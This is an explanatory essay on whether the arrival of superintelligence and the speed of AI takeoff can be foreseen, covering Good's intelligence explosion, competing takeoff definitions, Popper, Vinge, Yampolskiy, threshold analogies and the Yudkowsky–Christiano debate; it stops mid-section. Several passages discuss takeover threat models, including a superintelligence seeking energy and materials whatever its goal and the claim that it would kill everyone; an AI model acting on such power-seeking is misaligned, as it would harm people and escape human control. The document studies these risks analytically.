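# Can the route to superintelligence be foreseen, and how predictable is takeoff?

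## What it would mean to foresee a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, from mathematics and engineering to planning and persuasion. Nobody has built one, but many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build human-level AI within the next decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written at one of them, Google DeepMind. People have argued since the 1960s about whether machines would go beyond human level, and how quickly. A separate question is how much of this anyone could know in advance.

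Most of the leading AI systems today are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what should follow. Developers train the model rather than programming its abilities one by one. They run it over a vast body of text and adjust billions of internal numbers, a little at a time, so that its predictions improve. Then they train it further on narrower tasks. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, and using more of it has generally produced better models. Researchers measure the improvement with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which they can score every model the same way.

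Scores do not rise evenly across fields. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because systems that answer expert-level science questions still struggle to count the objects in a picture. "Human level" is therefore an imprecise reference point, since a system can be far above it in one field and below it in another.

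### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic argument for expecting superintelligence soon after human-level AI comes from the statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than any human could, and that machine could presumably design a still better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

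Good's argument gives a reason to think that each machine could improve on the last, but no reason to think that the improvements would stay large. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the second designs one 5% better, the third 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but the machines never get more than about 21% better than the first. Whether real AI research behaves like this is an empirical question, and Good had no data on it.

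Writers today distinguish two ideas that Good treated as one. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress that results from this loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe it as years of advances in months or less. The loop can exist without the explosion, and according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), some version of it already does, since AI companies report that their own models speed up their research. It would become an explosion if it grew strong enough that progress accelerated even if compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains have not reached that threshold yet but are probably getting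 close.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is one way it could happen. Another is a large increase in compute, with people still doing most of the research.

### Five forecasts

Foreseeing a superintelligence could mean predicting any of at least five things: whether it will arrive at all, when, by which route (the particular methods, discoveries and order of events), how fast the takeoff will go, and what the system will do afterwards. Good's article touches on all five, and some of his answers have held up better than others.

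Good had no doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow once the machine existed. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century (extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*), but nobody did. He guessed, from a numerical comparison with the brain, that it would need to be "ultraparallel", with very many parts calculating at the same time. This was a decent guess, because the chips that train today's models work that way. But the longest section of his article is about cell assemblies, groups of neurons that fire together, and today's language models owe little to that theory. He used the word "explosion" but gave no rate. He wrote that society would change "in an unimaginable way", which is close to declining to forecast the aftermath.

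A forecaster can thus be right about one of the five and badly wrong about another. The route is also likely to be harder to foresee than the rest. Muehlhauser (2012), surveying the case for an intelligence explosion, refused to tell detailed stories about the future because a story made of many probable steps is itself improbable. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of happening, given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35%.

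Superintelligence would arrive if any one of several routes succeeded, so its arrival can be more likely than the success of any particular route. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes: scaling up existing methods, finding a new paradigm, recursive self-improvement, and emergence from large collectives of AI agents. (Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), has a different list.) Several of these could happen in parallel. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has an independent 20% chance of success by some date. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, even though each route will probably fail. The routes are not actually independent, since they draw on the same compute and researchers, so the combined chance would be lower. It would still be at least as high as the chance for the most likely single route.

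The forecast of speed has its own trap, which is vocabulary. The best-known classes are Bostrom's. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives them as follows:

- slow takeoff: decades or centuries
- moderate takeoff: months or years
- fast takeoff: minutes to days

The classes matter because they differ in what people could still do. A slow takeoff gives governments time to react and lets engineers test each stronger system before building the next, while a fast one leaves hardly anybody able to respond. Bostrom reasoned from an equation that divides the effort going into the problem by its difficulty. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

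Other authors use the same words for different durations. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it takes months and slow if it takes years or longer. In CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, a slow takeoff can take months. A six-month takeoff could therefore be called moderate, fast or slow, depending on the source. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth instead. As *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains, he considers takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year.

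The endpoints also differ. Bostrom measures the time until a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Genewein and colleagues set a lower threshold, a system more capable than large organisations of humans, though this is still higher than outperforming the best individuals. Two forecasters could therefore expect exactly the same events and still give different durations.

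### Speed, continuity and predictability

Much of the disagreement about takeoff comes from treating speed, continuity and predictability as one property. Speed is how much changes in a given time. Continuity is the absence of sudden jumps above the past trend, so even steep progress can be continuous. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, who speaks of a discontinuity when an advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what the past trend would give. She measures its size by the years of earlier progress that would have brought the same gain. If a score has been rising by two points a year and then leaps by twenty, that is a ten-year discontinuity. Predictability is whether somebody, knowing what could be known at the time, had good grounds to expect what happened.

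The compute in the largest AI training runs shows progress that is fast and also continuous. It has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, by Genewein and colleagues' figures, which multiplies to roughly a millionfold, and it did so along a fairly steady line. (The recent part of the line is less certain than it looks. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a similar rate, 4.5-fold, but they report a 90% interval for 2022 to 2024 that runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year, because much of the data consists of outside estimates.)

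The industrial revolution is the usual example of progress that was continuous but that hardly anybody foresaw. Output did not leap from one year to the next, and someone who extrapolated each decade from the one before would seldom have been far wrong. But technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so someone who extrapolated the nineteenth century from the eighteenth would have missed the acceleration. Continuity therefore helps with short-range forecasts, but it helps with long-range ones only if the trend does not change.

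CeSIA describes continuity as a measure of "surprise", which fits Grace's definition, since that refers to what one would have extrapolated. But a development that looks continuous in hindsight can still surprise people at the time, because they have to pick a measure and bet that its trend will hold, while an analyst looking back knows which measure mattered and where its trend began. A jump also need not surprise everyone. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity in explosive power, but the physicists of the Manhattan Project had set out to produce that jump, and the public learned of it afterwards.

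### What counts as foreseeing

Many people have published dates for human-level AI or superintelligence, and some of them could be right by chance. If a thousand people each picked a year at random from the next fifty, and the event happened within those fifty years, about twenty would have the right year. A correct prediction is therefore not enough to show that the event could be foreseen. The forecaster must also have had good grounds for it. One such forecaster is enough, even if nobody listened.

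In other fields, a track record shows whether a forecaster is skilled or lucky. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews the evidence, much of it from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Over fifteen years, Tetlock found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasting. In a later tournament, where most questions resolved within months, the best amateurs beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. The organisers graded forecasts by the Brier score, which adds the squared errors on both possible answers, so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if the event happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.5. The top group scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants, and had reached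 0.07 by the end of the second.

Sotala, citing work by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, reports that forecasting skill needs stable regularities and quick, clear feedback. Superintelligence would arrive only once, so nobody can practise forecasting it, and a good record on elections or missile tests may not carry over. Forecasters therefore have to give more evidence for their predictions about superintelligence.

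To count as foresight, a prediction needs a stated reason, so that other people can check the reasoning as facts come in and don't credit a correct date that came from a faulty argument. Good's guess about parallel machines meets this requirement. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus are harder to judge. One of its questions asks when the first general AI system will appear and lists the tests such a system must pass, including a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. On 5 February 2025 the median answer was mid-2030, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. That forecast is precise and easy to score, but it combines the answers of many people who have different reasons, or none, so when the median moves it may be hard to tell which argument has failed.

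A forecast also needs a stated probability. Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. That is a fair account of what experts disagree about, but because it doesn't assign probabilities to the three outcomes, hardly any course of events could count against it. It would be odd to credit it in 2030 with having foreseen whichever outcome occurred.

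The remaining condition is that a forecast be detailed enough to act on. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI systems will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A government could plan around that forecast and anyone could check it, but it doesn't include a probability. Adding detail can also make a forecast worse, because each added step lowers the probability that the whole forecast is right, as Muehlhauser's arithmetic shows. Decision-makers mostly need to know a takeoff's rough date, speed, main driver and early signs, not its technical details.

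A takeoff counts as unforeseen only if nobody beforehand held a forecast with a reason, a probability and usable detail. This test applies to each of the five forecasts separately, so people could foresee the date fairly well and miss the route entirely. An engineer inside an AI company might also hold such a forecast privately, which would be real foresight but wouldn't help anyone outside the company.

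Three positions on how much foresight is possible dominate the debate. The first, which goes back to the writer Vernor Vinge, is that nobody can in principle predict an intelligence greater than their own. The second is that AI's abilities will jump once it crosses some threshold. The third is that measured trends already show the broad shape of what is coming. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* traces a similar division to a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk and a defender of the sudden jump. The table gives a simple version of each position, but individual authors often mix them.

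| Can anyone foresee... | Unpredictable in principle | Thresholds make the jump sudden | Trends show the broad shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether it happens | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the trends hold |
| when | Roughly, because the date falls before prediction breaks down | Hardly, because the threshold gives no clear notice | Within a range of years |
| by which route | Only up to about human level | The mechanism, but not the discovery that sets it off | The main driver, without the technical details |
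| how fast | No | Yes: very fast | Roughly, from measured rates |
| what it does afterwards | No | The general outcome, but not the particular moves | Barely, because the trends measure ability and not aims |

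## The argument that a greater intelligence cannot be predicted in principle

Four arguments support the view that a superintelligence is unpredictable in principle. The philosopher Karl Popper argued from the growth of knowledge. Vernor Vinge and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy each argued from the gap between a lesser mind and a greater one. The fourth argument applies theorems about computer programs to AI. All four establish some limit on forecasting, but they mostly limit predictions of the route to superintelligence and of what the system does afterwards, and hardly limit predictions of when it will arrive.

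### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Popper was attacking the idea, which he found in Marx and others, that history follows laws from which people can read off its next stages. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five steps to which Popper reduced his case in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Three of them carry the argument:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
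2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

(The other two steps conclude that there can be no theory of history on the model of theoretical physics, and that the search for one is misguided.)

Premise 1 needs little defence in the case of AI, where progress consists largely of people finding out how to build better systems, so the argument depends mainly on premise 2. Popper argued for that premise by saying that if we knew today what we will only find out tomorrow, we would already have found it out. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known illustration. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and has thereby invented the wheel, so the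 prediction can no longer come true.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that premise 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and don't know now, then nobody has any of it now, but this doesn't show how much of it there will be. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article still considers large unforeseen discoveries likely because the past is full of them, which is a good reason but a historical one, not a logical one.

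Popper admitted that his short argument for premise 2 was not a proof, but said he had a formal one elsewhere. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface, quotes his account of that proof, which is that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. This limit would also apply to a superintelligence, but it does not rule out one system predicting another. It matters for the content of future science because humanity as a whole has no outside observer to predict its results.

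MacIntyre's forecaster invented the wheel only because the prediction described it. A prediction that people would soon move heavy loads with much less effort would not have required inventing anything. Mises Wire mentions people in the early twentieth century who correctly predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. So Popper and MacIntyre show that nobody can know the content of a discovery beforehand, but this does not rule out predicting the rate at which discoveries come. A patent office, for example, can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing any of the inventions.

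*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a much stronger conclusion. It criticizes *AI 2027*, a detailed takeoff scenario published in 2025, and argues that any attempt to specify the course of scientific advance is prophecy, even if it looks statistical. Popper's reasoning supports this claim for particular discoveries but not for dates. He claimed to rule out predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences the outcome, and he allowed forecasts of what will happen under stated conditions, such as those economists make.

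Content and rate are not fully separable, though, because a discovery that nobody could have described beforehand can end a trend that looked reliable. Malthus, McDonough's example of a failed prophet, predicted mass starvation by comparing the rate of population growth with a finite supply of resources, and later discoveries in farming proved him wrong. Popper's argument explains how this happens but not how often, which a forecaster who extrapolates a trend needs to know.

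McDonough argues that a forecast can also fail because people read it and respond. Capitalists could read Marx, learn where he thought their system was weak, and change it. A published date for superintelligence could likewise lead governments to slow the work down or investors to speed it up. Such reactions make the date less certain, but a forecaster can try to allow for them, as central banks do when they publish inflation forecasts.

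The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Popper and rejects probabilities as well. According to the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on How to Think About The Future*, he thinks the concept of probability doesn't apply here because we don't know the possible outcomes. This is a serious objection to putting probabilities on routes, since any list of routes may omit the one somebody actually takes. It is much weaker against dates, because we can list every outcome by including each future year and "never". Deutsch could reply that the probabilities given to those years would still have no basis. That would be a fair demand for evidence, but it wouldn't show that prediction is impossible in principle.

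### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge was a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, and he came to the problem as a writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes his recollection of trying to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him that he couldn't write it and that nobody else could either. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned this into a claim about the real future. Writers who extrapolated technology carefully, he observed, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity, a point at which "our models must be discarded". He didn't set the reasoning out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

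1. We forecast with models that fit a world in which humans make the important decisions and discoveries.
2. After the singularity, minds greater than ours will make them.
3. Models of human behaviour won't describe what those minds do.
4. So our forecasts fail from that point on.

The conclusion does not follow, because many of our models are not models of human behaviour. Several people made this reply to Vinge, and *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) collects some of their answers. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, argued that the laws of physics still exclude some futures. Nick Bostrom expected superintelligences to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and expected competing ones to behave in ways that economics could partly predict. He also suggested working out the values of the people who will build the first superintelligence, since it would reshape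 the world to match those values. This suggestion rests on the large assumption that the builders succeed in giving the system their values.

Hal Finney gave a version of this reply in a 1998 email debate, which survives as *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). People often say that we would understand superhuman minds no better than insects understand us. Finney pointed out that insects predict us at the level of detail that matters to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches have long prospered in human company. We might likewise be able to predict a few simple things about superhuman minds. The analogy offers limited comfort, because avoiding large animals protects butterflies mainly while humans take no interest in them, and it doesn't protect them from insecticide.

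Vinge narrowed his claim in the same debate, writing that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He listed a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity at all as possibilities. The economist Robin Hanson complained that this amounted to saying that big changes would come once there were superhumans, and he had a point. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it no longer rules out prediction, because people can predict many things they don't understand.

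Vinge gave a date for the singularity, based on trends in computer hardware, because the date lies on our side of the wall. As for the route, he thought the triggering event would probably come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved. Most of a takeoff would happen beyond the wall, so a strict reading of his argument rules out forecasting how long it lasts, but Vinge still expected it to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. Physical constraints, such as the time needed to build factories and run experiments, could limit the speed whatever the minds in charge were thinking.

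### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy tried to turn Vinge's intuition into a theorem. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if its final goals are known. A proof by contradiction assumes the opposite of what it wants to show and derives something impossible. His runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
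2. That person can then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the superintelligence would do.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Chess illustrates step 2. If you knew every move that Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess program, would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself.

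The proof works only if step 1 means *all* the decisions. Someone who could predict nine decisions out of ten would match the superintelligence on those nine and might do much worse on the tenth, so there would be no contradiction. The proof therefore shows that every human forecaster must get some decision wrong, but not how often. Some decisions will be easy to predict, for instance when a chess player in check has only one legal move. Arbital makes a related exception for simple, closed domains where humans already know the best play. In noughts and crosses, for example, a machine has no way of playing that would baffle a careful adult.

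Step 3 is also open to question. In a comment under Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a reader asks whether a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper to find its exact moves. This is possible in principle, but it would take an infeasible amount of time, and nobody would call it chess skill. The proof therefore needs the condition, which Arbital states for chess, that the person predicts without a machine's help. With a machine, prediction can be trivial, because a second copy of the program given the same input will produce the same output unless the program uses random numbers. But this wouldn't help anyone foresee a superintelligence, since the copy would itself be one.

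Yampolskiy allows that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. This is a significant concession, because statistical predictions can be useful even when exact ones are impossible. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain how the two kinds of prediction differ in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by only about ten days. Weather simulations become useless after roughly ten days, and beyond that historical averages for the location do better. From such averages we can predict that July in Oslo will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next July.

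Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably, so even statistical forecasts fail. A world run by a superintelligence might be like that, but Yampolskiy's proof doesn't show that it would be.

Of the five forecasts, the proof applies to the one about what the system does afterwards, and only to the details. It does not apply to whether or when a superintelligence will arrive, because it assumes that one exists. It may apply to the last stretch of the route. If AI systems that already outperform humans end up doing the research, humans won't be able to predict all of their choices of method.

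### Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility

Yampolskiy also cites two results about computer programs, with a sentence on each. One is Rice's theorem, from 1953. As an argument about AI it would go:

1. No method can decide, for every program, whether the program will show a given non-trivial behaviour.
2. An AI system is a program.
3. So no method can decide how an AI system will behave.

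"Non-trivial" means only that some programs show the behaviour and others don't. Printing the word "yes" is an example.

Premise 1 rests on Alan Turing's earlier result that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose such a method existed. You could then write a program that applies the method to its own code and does the opposite of the answer, running for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". The method would give the wrong answer for this program, which contradicts the assumption that it works for every program.

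Suppose you had a method that could tell, for any program, whether it ever prints "yes". For any program, you could write a new one that runs it with its output hidden, then prints "yes" once it has stopped. The new program prints "yes" if and only if the old one stops. You could therefore use the method to tell whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible, so no such method can exist. Rice showed that the same argument applies to every non-trivial behaviour.

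The argument about AI fails at step 3. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but someone can still know exactly what a given program will do. Anyone who reads a one-line program that prints "no" and stops can see that it will never print "yes". The theorem also depends on programs that may run forever. You can find out what a program does in its first hour by running it for an hour.

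A superintelligence would be one particular program, or a few, and its builders would have some choice about which. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who suggest inspecting a smarter system's design to predict its consequences, or choosing a design for the consequences it would have. Today's developers have little of that choice, since training produces billions of numbers that nobody wrote and that are very hard to read. But this difficulty comes from how people currently build AI and has little to do with Rice's theorem.

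Computational irreducibility, an idea of the physicist Stephen Wolfram, is more relevant. Some processes have a shortcut. Suppose a coin starts heads up and somebody turns it over once a minute. After a hundred minutes it will show heads, because a hundred is even, and you don't have to follow the turns to know it. A process is irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that the only way to learn its outcome is to go through all the steps. Wolfram's standard examples are rows of black and white cells in which every cell changes colour by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. For some rules nobody has found a way to get the thousandth row without working out the rows before it. The argument about AI is then:

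1. Nobody can learn the outcome of an irreducible process except by running it or watching it run.
2. The development of AI, or the behaviour of a superintelligence, is an irreducible process.
3. So nobody can learn the outcome in advance.

Nobody has proved premise 2, though it seems likely enough for the exact details. Premise 1, however, is true only of exact outcomes. Yampolskiy reports work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who took irreducible systems of cells and built simpler systems that reproduced their large-scale behaviour while ignoring the small-scale detail. Some of these simpler systems could be predicted without running every step. Physicists do something similar when they predict the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules. This isn't possible for every process, and it may not be possible for AI, but irreducibility doesn't rule it out. The date and speed of a takeoff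 are large-scale quantities, while the order of the discoveries and the system's later moves are small-scale detail.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess shows that someone can be confident of a result without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. A spectator watching a human play Stockfish 17, a chess program far better than any human, can't reliably predict the program's next move, because that would take as much skill as Stockfish has. But the spectator can easily predict the winner, as *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* points out on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty. The more intelligent a program is, the less confident we are about its exact actions and the more confident we are about where they will lead.

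This looks paradoxical, since the players' moves determine the winner. Arbital resolves it with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the spectator's own probabilities for Deep Blue's moves. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and that the spectator, who knows little about chess, gives each a probability of 5%. The spectator then has the same expectations about each program's next move, but still expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes an odd move, the spectator will think it has probably found something good, whereas an odd move by RandomBlue will look like a probable blunder. The spectator's prediction of the result therefore comes from knowing Deep Blue's goal and how good it is at achieving it, not from predicting its moves.

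Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains when an outcome can be predicted without predicting the steps that lead to it, using the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive, provided that your friend wants to get you there, plans competently and knows the city.

To forecast what a superintelligence will do, we would also need to know its goal, which is the hard part. Stockfish's programmers decided that it should try to win, but no line of code in a trained model states its aim. Arbital argues that some prediction is possible even so. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. In the same way, we can make the vague forecast that a superintelligence, once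 it exists, would probably seek energy and materials whatever its final goal.

Vingean uncertainty is harder to apply to the route by which the system arises. The next discovery in AI research is as hard to predict as the friend's next turn, but confidence about the outcome requires the same conditions as in the driving example. Many AI companies want to build superintelligence, so there is a destination of a sort. But unlike a single driver, they compete with each other, and governments may stop them. More importantly, Stockfish has a long record of winning, while nobody has ever built a superintelligence or knows whether current research will lead to one. Yudkowsky does extend the idea beyond single minds to natural selection, where we can't predict the exact form of the next organism, but natural selection had been producing working organisms for billions of years before anyone had a theory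 of it.

Even if all the conditions held, they would justify confidence only that superintelligence will arrive, not a prediction of when. A spectator who is sure that Stockfish will win can't say how many moves it will take, and a passenger who wants to predict when the car will reach the airport needs to know how long the drive usually takes.

The arguments from principle imply a strong limit on foreseeing the exact route to superintelligence, because a complete description of a discovery already is the discovery. They imply a similar limit on foreseeing the later actions of a system that thinks better than its forecasters. The date could also be hard to predict for the same reason. If superintelligence depends on one missing idea, it will come when somebody has the idea, and a forecaster who can't describe the idea has little to go on. If it depends on thousands of small improvements,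 their contents matter much less, and their combined rate may be regular enough to extrapolate. Which case is closer to the truth is an empirical question about how AI research works. The arguments so far therefore don't rule out a good forecast of when a takeoff will begin or how fast it will go.

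## The argument that thresholds will make the jump sudden

A good forecast of AI's abilities could still be a poor forecast of their effects. A quantity can rise smoothly until it passes a critical point, after which a little more of it changes everything. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument about AI in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on their book's companion site. It has four steps:

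1. In some systems, a small gain past a critical point has enormous effects.
2. Intelligence probably has at least one such point, because our ancestors seem to have crossed one.
3. Nobody understands intelligence well enough to know where such points lie for AI.
4. So AI could go from manageable to overwhelming with little warning, even if every measured trend has been smooth.

Nobody disputes step 1, but people disagree about whether AI resembles the systems that have thresholds, and about whether anyone could locate a threshold before reaching it.

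Yudkowsky and Soares's better-known claim, that superintelligence would kill everyone, does not depend on this argument. They write that thresholds "don't matter all that much, in the end", because AI that overtook humans slowly would still overtake them. They do think a very fast takeoff is "decently likely", and they use it as a reason to act early. A reader could also accept that there will be sudden jumps and still doubt that they would be fatal.

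### What the analogies assume

A nuclear chain reaction is the clearest example of a threshold. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms or escape. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and the factor is 0.999, on average less than one neutron is left after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, there are about 22 million. Adding a little uranium can move the factor from one value to the other without changing how the individual atoms behave.

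But physicists could see this threshold coming. Below it, each neutron from outside produces a chain of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons on average, counting itself, where *k* is the multiplication factor. The chain averages 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team measured this growth in 1942 as they added layers to the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium in Chicago, and they calculated beforehand roughly which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. Once it did, the reaction doubled only about every two minutes, because some neutrons emerged after a delay. So a threshold can be foreseen, and crossing it need not be fast. The analogy also assumes that improvements in AI cause further improvements in the way that neutrons release more neutrons, and only evidence about AI research can show whether they do.

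The comparison with chimpanzees is more direct because it concerns intelligence itself. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but its large-scale anatomy is very similar, with no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans have reached the moon. Brain size would have been a poor way to predict this. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons but had no comparable effect.

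This analogy assumes that the difference lies in individual brains. The forecasting project AI Impacts points out in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it may lie largely in groups, because language lets people share discoveries and build on them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, which has had some knowledge of both from the start. They also note that language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, if an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is right. That is five successive fourfold increases, and none of them changed the world as much as the arrival of humans did. The next increase still could, but the comparison with chimpanzees gives no reason to single it out.

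The third analogy, as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes it, compares general intelligence to a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". Suppose an AI system always succeeds at nine of a task's ten stages but gets through the tenth only 1% of the time. It will finish the task in 1% of its attempts. If its success rate at the tenth stage rises to 90%, it will finish 90% of them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest long-term memory and continuous learning as possible missing parts, and say there could be a dozen others.

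The analogy works best if the incomplete machine is nearly useless. Today's AI systems lack some human abilities but are already useful enough to sell, so a missing part would have to add a great deal to what they can do now to cause a sudden jump. People can also watch for progress on a part they already suspect is missing, such as memory, so a jump that nobody could foresee would come from a part nobody had thought of.

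### The missing fire alarm

It may be impossible to locate the threshold, and Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that there will be no clear signal shortly before AI reaches it either. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work that humans can.) He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects the evidence for approaching AGI to be like the smoke, which people can always explain away.

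He also argued that important technologies often seem decades away, even to leading researchers, a few years before they arrive. His historical examples mostly hold up.

Yudkowsky writes that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. The brothers flew in December 1903. The dates are right, but the remark comes from Wright's recollection in a 1908 speech. Others were more hopeful at the time. Samuel Langley, who headed the Smithsonian Institution, had flown steam-powered models in 1896 and was building a piloted version with US government money. It crashed for the last time nine days before the Wrights succeeded.

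According to the essay, Ernest Rutherford dismissed net energy from atomic fission as "moonshine" in 1933. The word and the year are correct, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. On 11 September 1933, Rutherford warned against hoping for power from "the transmutation of atoms", which physicists achieved at the time by laboriously bombarding them with particles. The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction.

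**Enrico Fermi.** According to the essay, Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he achieved one. The figure comes from Szilard's later account, in which Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him, put the chance at 10%. The gap was closer to four years, since they spoke in early 1939 and the Chicago pile started in December 1942. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi later guessed useful nuclear power would take fifty years, but admits to having lost the citation, so this claim deserves no weight.

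An event that happens does not refute a forecast that gave it a ten per cent chance. By Szilard's account, Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Szilard had taken the possibility seriously since 1933. He wrote that an experiment he carried out in March 1939 left him with little doubt that "the world was headed for grief".

The cases show that an expert's feeling that a technology is far off is weak evidence, but they don't show that nobody can see it coming. Szilard had a specific mechanism in mind nine years before the pile worked, although he had no date. Yudkowsky would reply that outsiders had no way to pick the one correct enthusiast out of the crowd, which is a fair point about public warning. But he chose cases in which the experts were wrong, and he doesn't count the technologies that they correctly called distant. His essay is also about warning rather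 than speed, and a takeoff could last ten years without producing any sign that everyone accepted.

### Christiano's replies

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about thresholds in a long written exchange. Yudkowsky first went through a 2018 essay by Christiano, and then the two debated directly. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy gradually before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, though Astral Codex Ten reports that he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

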